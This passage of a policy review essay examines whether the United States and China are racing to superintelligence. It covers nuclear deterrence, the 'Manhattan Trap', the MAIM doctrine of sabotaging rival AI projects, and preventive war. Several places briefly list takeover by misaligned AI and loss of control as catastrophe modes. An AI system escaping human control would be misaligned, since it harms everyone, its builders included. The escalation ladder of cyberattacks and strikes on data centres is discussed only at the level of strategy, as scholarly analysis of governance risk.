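or about 63%. Even if the chance of destroying each launcher were 99.9%, the probability would be almost 10%, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads for several cities. The figures are only illustrative, but a leader would be staking those cities on a calculation that nobody had been able to test.

The other side would also respond. Fearon's examples include decoys, command systems with no connection to outside networks, and missiles that change course at random. If AI could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and China could put them in Lake Qinghai. If missile defence became perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities, much as traffickers do with drugs. Russia has already been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it is concerned about American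 missile defences.

Fearon's argument is convincing for any AI whose abilities people can describe today, but less so for a superintelligence, whose limits he has to guess because nobody has seen one. He admits that he does not know what a country could do if AI learned to brainwash or extort its leaders, and he takes no considered view on AI that pursues its own aims. His countermeasures also take time, so a very sudden advance might succeed before a rival could adapt. A world with nuclear bombs hidden in foreign cities would also be far more dangerous than today's, even if nobody could win a nuclear war.

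A smaller advantage could still matter. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An AI that removed every enemy intrusion from its owner's networks while disabling the enemy's communications could greatly strengthen the owner's conventional forces, at least for a while. These possibilities are a good reason for the United States not to fall far behind, but they do not justify the risks a country might accept to avoid complete domination.

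### How long a lead would last

Even very advanced AI might not give a state a decisive advantage over a rival just behind it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The size of the gap would then matter more than who reached a particular level first. Finke puts the current American lead at around seven months, which may be much too small to be decisive.

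Copying is also easier than inventing. A company can train its model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. Dodge and Hochberg think the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly did this with Western models to build R1. Spies might also steal a model outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop the best-resourced states. In 2025, experts generally put AI companies at level two or three. The Manhattan Project is an awkward model here because Soviet spies obtained key information from it.

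A stolen model is of limited use without the chips to run it. Miles Brundage, in the RAND and Perry World House volume, expects a lack of computing power to be the main constraint on states just behind the United States. The United States could therefore keep an advantage in chips even after its secrets are stolen, and preserving that advantage is one purpose of its export controls.

The other reply is that AI may soon do most AI research. If this made the leader's progress ten times faster before its rivals could do the same, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this feedback loop may already be visible, because AI agents have become crucial to AI engineering. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that developers are also most likely to lose control of AI during such rapid progress, and a state gains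 no advantage from an AI it does not control. A rival that saw the gap widening could also try sabotage.

### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it for safety work. With a seven-month lead, five months of extra safety work would leave two, and espionage might already have erased those. The government would have to accept a smaller lead just when its new system looked most valuable. Dodge and Hochberg's advice to go "as quickly as possible" does not seem to leave any point at which the leader could stop.

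Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the most capable AI a developer has built does not exceed the most capable AI it could handle safely at that time. Safety tests can show that a developer is about to exceed this limit, but they help only if the developer can stop. Much current safety research consists of such tests, so a race reduces its value by making it harder to stop. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers also have half as long to study and use each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

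Advocates can answer that more capable AI would do safety research faster. That might make up for the lost time if the leader assigned enough of it to the job, but competition gives the leader a reason to put that labour into making the next model more capable. Some necessary work is also political. Legislatures have to pass laws, and governments have to reassure the loser of the race so that it does not start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

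- a takeover by AI with the wrong goals
- misuse by whoever controls it
- a preventive war
- a series of social disruptions that ends in collapse
- a gradual transfer of power from people to AI under competitive pressure

A technical method for giving AI the right goals would deal directly with only the first.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these assumptions make a race self-defeating.

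If an American superintelligence would cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China would have to see the project as a threat to its existence. It could try to steal the results, and success would shrink or eliminate the American lead. If American security were good enough to prevent this, China would have more reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could avoid this dilemma. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing, so the United States would not need to race either. China might not discover how far the project had got, but such a large project would be very hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time for safety.

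The next danger is losing control of the AI. To defeat every other military and every other AI, a system would probably have to improve extremely quickly, which would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling it. If it escaped control, the country that built it would be in as much danger as its enemies.

If the United States succeeded, the company, project leader or officials in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A project intended to protect democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States, especially if a small group had built the system quickly and in secret.

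The argument about espionage is a problem for anyone who shares Aschenbrenner's premises, but it does not prove that war would follow. China might decide to wait because it expects a strike on American data centres to bring nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman reply that a limited attack might look less risky than permanent subordination. If Fearon is right that deterrence would survive, China would have no good reason to attack, but the United States would also have much less reason to hurry. In another chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a mistaken fear of being disarmed could start a war.

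Advocates who want only a general technological lead mostly avoid the trap. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue such a lead without racing to superintelligence.

### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from racing. Holding back is better whenever *q* is more than one ninth, or about 11%.

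Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum build a similar picture by starting with the payoffs as an advocate of racing might see them and changing one number at a time.

| What the payoffs take into account | Neither races | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Greater dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
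| Benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first two rows, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the third, racing is still better unless the state is certain that its rival will hold back. Only the last row gives a state good reason to hold back under uncertainty, and only if *q* is more than one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers, so these thresholds are illustrative. But restraint becomes attractive because a payoff rises from 3 to 5, and that rise depends on cooperation or deterrence working. Dodge and Hochberg deny that cooperation would work, so the table will not persuade them.

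### What advocates can reply

Katzke and Futerman give one of the best replies themselves. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence. It estimates a 10% chance of losing control of the system if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A state concerned only with its own survival would take the smaller risk and build the system, even though this endangers everyone.

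The example favors racing only if American restraint leaves the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 20%. If restraint reduced that chance to 5%, holding back would be safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect restraint to lower the chance somewhat, because a country that races convinces its rivals that they must race too. They do not say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, since they consider that certainty unrealistic. But the case for racing requires only a high enough probability that the rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way. The US government has since declared a race for AI in general, while China's intentions remain disputed.

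An advocate might also say that if one country is going to dominate the world, it should be a democracy with courts and elections, despite the risk of a coup. This preference is reasonable if the democracy and its rival can both control their AI, but it doesn't address the danger that neither can.

### Could faster development make war less likely?

Sarah Kreps, in the RAND and Perry World House volume, argues that developing AGI quickly could make the world more stable. In her view, the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how capable their rivals are and assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Shortening that period would leave less time for mistakes. AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would react to sanctions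 or a blockade, particularly if several countries ran simulations using shared methods.

Kreps's argument depends on states being able to observe each other's progress, through evidence such as published test results and estimates of computing use. A race makes such observation less likely, because secrecy protects a lead. Kreps accepts that a state that shared this information while its rival did not could be at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. Brundage, writing in the same volume, thinks rapid competition is itself the danger, because it leads developers to neglect safety and security.

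The Cold War comparison also supports openness more than speed. Both sides built nuclear weapons very quickly before 1962, but crises still happened. Relations became somewhat steadier afterwards, helped by a direct line between the two governments and by satellites that let each side count the other's missiles. For AI, Kreps suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring data centres' energy use. Inspectors could use the same measures to enforce a treaty.

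## The case for deterring a rival by threat of sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AI project can threaten to wreck it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for a decisive advantage through AI, so no state makes one. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which any nuclear attack would have brought a devastating nuclear reply. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

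Hendrycks and colleagues both predict and recommend MAIM. They expect states to threaten dangerous AI projects whether or not anyone plans for it, and they want governments to organise those threats to discourage a race without starting a war.

### Why a rival's project might be intolerable

If the United States were close to building a superintelligence, China and Russia would face two dangers. The United States might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and become able to disarm or dominate them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such an imbalance to the one between the Conquistadors and the Aztecs. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

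In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such a gap would open, because China was close behind when they wrote and could very likely have stolen American models. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could grow very quickly during an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research with no human involvement. It is uncertain whether the lead would be decisive, but China's leaders have a reason to attack if they believe it would be.

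States may also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI development. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have lax security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

### From spying to missile strikes

The threats in MAIM form an escalation ladder. A state begins with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, if those fail, military strikes on data centres. The top rung is attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other government a chance to stop, and shows that the attacker is willing to go further.

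Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain this escalation ladder in advance and discuss which projects would provoke them. States would also allow some inspection and leave their AI projects exposed enough for rivals to interfere with them. Building data centres far from cities would reduce the number of people an attack might kill.

Two other policies go with deterrence. The first, nonproliferation, is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, since they may have no data centre to threaten. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, protect models from theft and require safeguards on AI services. The second, competitiveness, is to use AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, so that a state can avoid a bid for dominance without falling far behind.

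Nonproliferation calls for tighter security than deterrence by sabotage allows. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should not seek the highest level of cybersecurity, because foreign governments need to see what a project is doing and be able to disrupt it without missiles. A laboratory could in principle keep out criminals but not the best-resourced states, but a weakness left open for Chinese intelligence might also help someone else.

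### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Deterrence generally needs a recognisable red line, a way to detect when a state crosses it, and a threat that is believable and painful enough to deter. It also needs assurance, meaning that a state that holds back can expect others to leave it alone.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | A nuclear attack | Some stage in the gradual development of AI |
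| Detection | Early-warning systems can see missiles coming | Spies or inspectors have to judge a rival's progress |
| Threat | Enough weapons survive to devastate the attacker | Sabotage may only delay the project |
| Assurance | A state that does not attack keeps its own weapons | A state that stops has to trust its rival to stop too |

The timing of the threat is different as well. Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack. Under MAIM, it has to act before the rival finishes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows why with a simple model. A state is considering a nuclear first strike that would cost *I* to launch. The strike has a probability *π* of destroying the enemy's weapons, and if it fails, retaliation does damage *D*. Attacking is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds

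(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

If *π* is 1% and the cost of launching is negligible, the gain would have to be 99 times the damage from retaliation to justify launching. Almost no gain is that large, so both sides wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds no similar safeguard in a race to AGI, because a loser that the winner completely dominates cannot retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and think critics make too much of it. MAIM does not require a state to survive an attack and strike back, or even to know who attacked it. A project faces the risk of sabotage whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. Their goal for MAIM is also more modest than MAD's. They want it to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a system with better verification.

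### Where to draw the line

A leading state could add a few chips at a time or make each training run slightly larger than the last, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival state crossed that line.

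They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response if it were destructive enough. They have not specified the threshold, and no rival has tested it by taking down the power grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. In both examples, though, everyone already recognises the act as hostile. Training a new model is ordinary business, so a government might cross the line without realising it.

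David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's proposed agreement, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the recursion comes too late to serve as a red line. In his view, AIs that develop software on their own may be very close to AIs that do AI research on their own. That leaves a short response window, the time between detecting a breakout and the point at which nobody can stop it. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after training it. A foreign government has to judge those capabilities from a distance.

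Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that if it were faster, inspections could support an earlier red line. This concession makes MAIM depend on inspections that it was supposed to help states obtain.

### Attacking on poor evidence

Abecassis makes the same point about the threats. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot see. It would have to threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, and the rival would probably treat that as blackmail. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues admit.

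Poor evidence could lead a state to attack a harmless project as well as to miss a dangerous one. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised this danger soon after the original paper appeared. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats their warning that states watching each other this closely could end up in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that expected to reach superintelligence before being attacked would also have a reason to hurry, since its new AI might be able to block the attack.

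According to Hendrycks and Khoja, these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. States that cannot see what their rivals are doing might attack early anyway, and agreed steps of escalation would at least give them options short of war. That is a good answer if governments already intend to attack such projects, but Mazarr doubts that they do. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition. If so, a public doctrine of sabotage could introduce a danger that neither side currently takes very seriously.

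### Would sabotage stop a determined rival?

A developer whose training run fails can go back to an earlier saved copy, rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, where participants play governments and companies, Abecassis has often seen the United States and China sabotage each other's AI projects. Both slowed down, but neither stopped. These exercises are a small sample and reflect the players' assumptions about sabotage. Mazarr goes further, saying that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

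The formula for a nuclear first strike can also describe a bid for superintelligence, with *π* as the chance of finishing despite sabotage and *D* as the loss if sabotage succeeds. If superintelligence is worth ten times as much to a government as the project it might lose, and racing has no other downsides, then racing is worthwhile when *π* is more than one in eleven. Sabotage would have to work about 91% of the time to deter it. If failure also brought punishment that made the total loss as large as the value of superintelligence, a 50% success rate would be enough. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to rely on broader punishment, meaning attacks on other things the rival values. Such deterrence by punishment is more likely to lead to war than deterrence by denial, which here means sabotaging the project so that it is more likely to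 fail.

A state may not dare to carry out either threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and the United States might dismiss their warnings as a bluff.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr add that a state that voluntarily stops its project loses roughly as much as it would from a successful attack, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if the rival continues. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, and might avoid the riskiest methods to escape attack. If it refused to negotiate and protected everything, other states would know that it was seeking dominance and could plan accordingly. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could slow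 a race, but that is a weaker claim than that no state would dare to start one.

Delaney later put numbers on the whole chain of events, with the United States as the leader:

- a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
- a 60% chance that, if so, its attacks delay American AI by at least six months
- a 60% chance that, if they do, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war

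Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are one person's judgements, and raising each by ten percentage points would give 39%, while lowering each by ten points would give 15%. Delaney also notes that the steps affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

### Assurance, and the alternative of resilience

A threat to attack unless a rival stops is useful only if the rival believes that stopping will keep it safe. If China sabotaged American AI while continuing to build its own, the United States would have no reason to slow down. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on itself, which would make a mutual slowdown easier to negotiate.

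Rivals also need reassurance from the leader. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "trampling" for the outcome they fear most, in which the leader uses a decisive advantage to undermine another country's survival. The United States could promise not to do this, and could even train its AIs to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, an option Delaney considers. But once it had a decisive advantage, nobody could make it keep the promise. MAIM avoids the problem by preventing any state from gaining that advantage, so a state's security would not depend on the leader's goodwill.

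Several analysts at RAND prefer to make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would promise not to sabotage each other's AI. They would also gather better intelligence, keep up with each other's progress, and disperse and protect their AI infrastructure. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the official policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War and recommends resilience as a way to deter conflict without disrupting American progress.

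Other proposals would protect AI projects by threatening retaliation against attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for the United States to commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state stole its models or attacked its AI infrastructure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an earlier suggestion by Baum and colleagues that credible threats to retaliate for such attacks could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully.

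However, protection can backfire. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, a rival that still wanted to stop them would have only missile strikes left. Resilience also does nothing to slow development. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, which would give a country behind the leader time to adapt. But if AI research suddenly sped up, well-protected data centres would not help a country that had already fallen years behind.

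### When leaders might choose a preventive attack

A preventive attack is one a state launches to stop a danger before it fully develops. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make such attacks more or less likely and applies them to AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI, the paper concludes that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI".

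Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM might fail because governments do not yet take superintelligence seriously enough to threaten war over it. If governments did take it that seriously, their threats would be more credible, but they would also be more likely to attack. A government convinced that it was about to lose its independence might not limit itself to the lower steps of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

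Governments could also misjudge who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could reach very different conclusions. A covert cyberattack could leave one side weaker than it realised, so it might enter a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided.

### An alternative to a treaty, or a way to enforce one?

In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty. Each state watches its rivals and decides for itself when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues distrust a voluntary moratorium because states could break it without consequences. But Hendrycks and Khoja describe their more stable version of MAIM as "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements, with inspections eventually supplementing espionage and sabotage. Delaney also thinks a lasting standoff would depend on verification, because without it each side would be tempted to break out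 first.

Abecassis recommends a version that is even closer to a treaty. He would move the red lines back to the manufacture of advanced chips and their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor much more easily than automated research. An attack at that stage would also be more likely to prevent superintelligence. However, this kind of deterrence would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI, because it would hold back development from the start. MIRI's agreement has similar limits and, as a last resort, similar attacks. It adds a rule that both powers accept in advance and a procedure for deciding whether someone has broken it, whereas under MAIM alone the state that feels threatened decides.

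One proposal from 2026 would extend deterrence to many states. An international body would concentrate most frontier compute at a few remote sites, and a minority of members, perhaps 30%, could jointly switch off a dangerous project. Individual states would remain able to attack the sites if someone took over the body. A great power would find it hard to protect its own project from such a vote. This makes the scheme attractive to smaller countries but gives the United States and China a strong reason to refuse it. The low threshold would also let a group of rivals stop a safe project for political reasons.

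## The case that the race is overstated

Some researchers think it is inaccurate to describe the United States and China as being in an AI race, or about to enter one. They also worry that governments that keep hearing about a race will start one. Supporters of a treaty, of American primacy and of deterrence by sabotage mostly assume that the two countries are already racing or soon will be.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the dangers of both race talk and an actual race, including giving developers a reason to cut corners on safety and making conflict more likely. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to work together.

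A change in beliefs can be enough to start a race. Even with the most cooperative payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider, a state should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If talk of a race lowers a government's estimate of that chance from 50% to 25%, the government should race, even though its rival has done nothing new.

### What counts as an arms race

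Political scientists use the term "arms race" more narrowly than politicians do. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which countries are in an arms race only if two or more of them increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not pressures at home. They must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign and defence policies. Military spending normally grows by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20% to 25%.

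Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the other conditions for an arms race, but that military AI spending was far too small. One estimate put US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. If the Pentagon had doubled that amount the next year, its total budget would have grown by only 0.7%.

Private companies spend much more on AI than militaries do, but Scharre noted that most of this money does not go into weapons. That is less reassuring now that the same model can write office software and find weaknesses in an enemy's networks. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, finds that defence and dual-use investment is booming and that the line between civil and military technology is blurring. A test based on military budgets could miss a build-up in company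 data centres.

Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. A country gains from such technologies by using them throughout its economy, which takes decades. Between 1830 and 1890, income per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7% in Russia. Europe's industrial lead eventually helped it to control most of the world's land, which supports part of the case for keeping ahead, but a lead of a few months would have made little difference.

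### Who promotes the story

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2026 paper, written with three co-authors, on how technology companies use the idea of a race with China. One of the co-authors describes the paper in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. American fears of losing a race began in 2017, when China set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

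Companies have often cited competition with China to oppose regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to the website, the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, including in a request for looser copyright rules on training data.

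Politicians of both parties talk the same way. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, spoke of AI's "Sputnik moment" within days of the Chinese company DeepSeek releasing a model in January 2025 (Liu and Widder, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, 2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that at a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman asked the senators for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down".

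A company's financial interest in a claim is a reason to check the claim but does not make it false. The companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Transformer's article discloses that its own main funder also paid for research groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's policy of containing China.

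### Is China racing?

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears in the United States: America must slow down before it builds an AI that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. Anyone who makes this argument needs to know what China is trying to do.

China's official plans give little evidence that its government is racing to superintelligence. According to Transformer, the main national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and deal with demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to concentrate the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would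 need to do.

Chinese state media reject the idea of a race too. Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) asks whether the leading powers can compete and cooperate without slipping into "permanent confrontation". This is weak evidence that the race is overstated, because a country that is behind has a reason to discourage the leader from racing.

Spending is harder to interpret. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that the state-owned Bank of China has announced a 1 trillion yuan investment, roughly $140 billion. It also cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, which suggests the government considers their knowledge strategically important.

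Chinese developers have different priorities, competing to make AI cheaper to run, get more people to use it and build it into physical machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes these priorities both to government policy and to constraints on the industry. If policy is the main reason, developers may keep these priorities for a long time. But if the main reason is a shortage of chips and money, they might build much larger models as soon as they can.

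The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are aiming for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive announced in 2025 that the company was pursuing superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". The post also gives jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

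The Communist Party has also begun to discuss the danger. In mid-November 2026, its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with what people want, and that humanity might not survive it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as only the journal's view. Officials who believe in an intelligence explosion might be more willing to accept limits, but they might instead decide that they cannot risk coming second.

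China has also presented itself as a supporter of international rules. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and Xi called for safeguards at the September 2026 summit. After Trump and Xi met in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", although China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. None of this has committed China to inspections or a limit on training.

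Chinese regulators have required security assessments of many public chatbots since 2023. The government can therefore make its companies submit to checks, which contradicts the claim that only American companies would face enforcement. But the rules mostly cover what chatbots tell the public, and a government that strictly controls political content could still be lax about the risk of losing control of AI.

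Overall, the evidence supports Rendall and colleagues' conclusion that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", at least in public. They also quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's stronger claim that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Even if that claim is true, Chinese companies could still build a dangerous system without their government deciding to race, so any controls on AI would have to cover those companies too.

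### Is the United States racing?

The evidence that the United States is racing is much stronger, although its leaders disagree about what winning would mean. Under Biden, some senior officials feared that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance, and the government restricted China's access to advanced chips. Trump's advisers have been less consistent. Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction", while David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Rendall and colleagues see the government's willingness to let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China as a sign that it is not consistently racing.

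The Pentagon's budget requests for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. That growth, about 31% a year, is well above Wallace's threshold. But the threshold applies to all military spending, and $1.8 billion was only about 0.25% of even the 2020 defence budget. The total also depends on what counts as AI, since the estimate Scharre used was already $5 billion for 2020. Palantir, which supplies AI and data software to militaries, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for faster military procurement of AI, so the share may have risen since 2024.

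American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns that so many statistics are available that people can choose ones to support almost any story about who is ahead. Its own review finds results that are mixed but point to an American lead.

Much of this spending comes from American companies competing with each other. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the only real race to AGI as one between companies based mostly in the United States. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper instead describes two "barely controlled" races, one between about five companies and the other between the two superpowers.

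If the strongest pressure on American AI companies comes from one another, the United States could relieve much of it with a law that applied to all of them, without waiting for a treaty. The law would work only for a while, because foreign developers would keep advancing, but the government would still be wrong to treat China as a reason to do nothing.

### The risks of starting a race

Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that if the United States deliberately raced to superintelligence, it could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI.

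Rendall and colleagues say least about the danger of losing, noting only that at most one side can win and that it might not be the United States. An advocate of racing would answer that a country can also fall behind by holding back. The danger of losing therefore counts against racing only if the race makes China try harder than it otherwise would. Rendall and colleagues think it could, because China may feel compelled to join a race it has not yet entered.

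A race could make war more likely by speeding up military AI and leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. Several governments have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but a weaker state losing ground might be tempted to automate the decision to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Competition over AI would also raise tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories.

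Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a preventive war over it, but Rendall and colleagues point out that the same disbelief may lead them to underestimate the risk of losing control.

Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control potentially the worst danger. They expect a race to leave less time for alignment research, divert resources from it, and make it much harder for the United States and China to do it together. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to debate the risks. A 2020 survey found 72 projects to develop AGI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

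Talk of an AI race may already be making cooperation harder. According to Transformer, a participant at a 2025 AI conference in Shanghai complained that the American AI Action Plan, with its opening line about a race for global dominance, had undercut people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In Washington, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for discussing international AI regulation alongside two Chinese scientists. These are only anecdotes, but in both countries the people under pressure favoured more caution.

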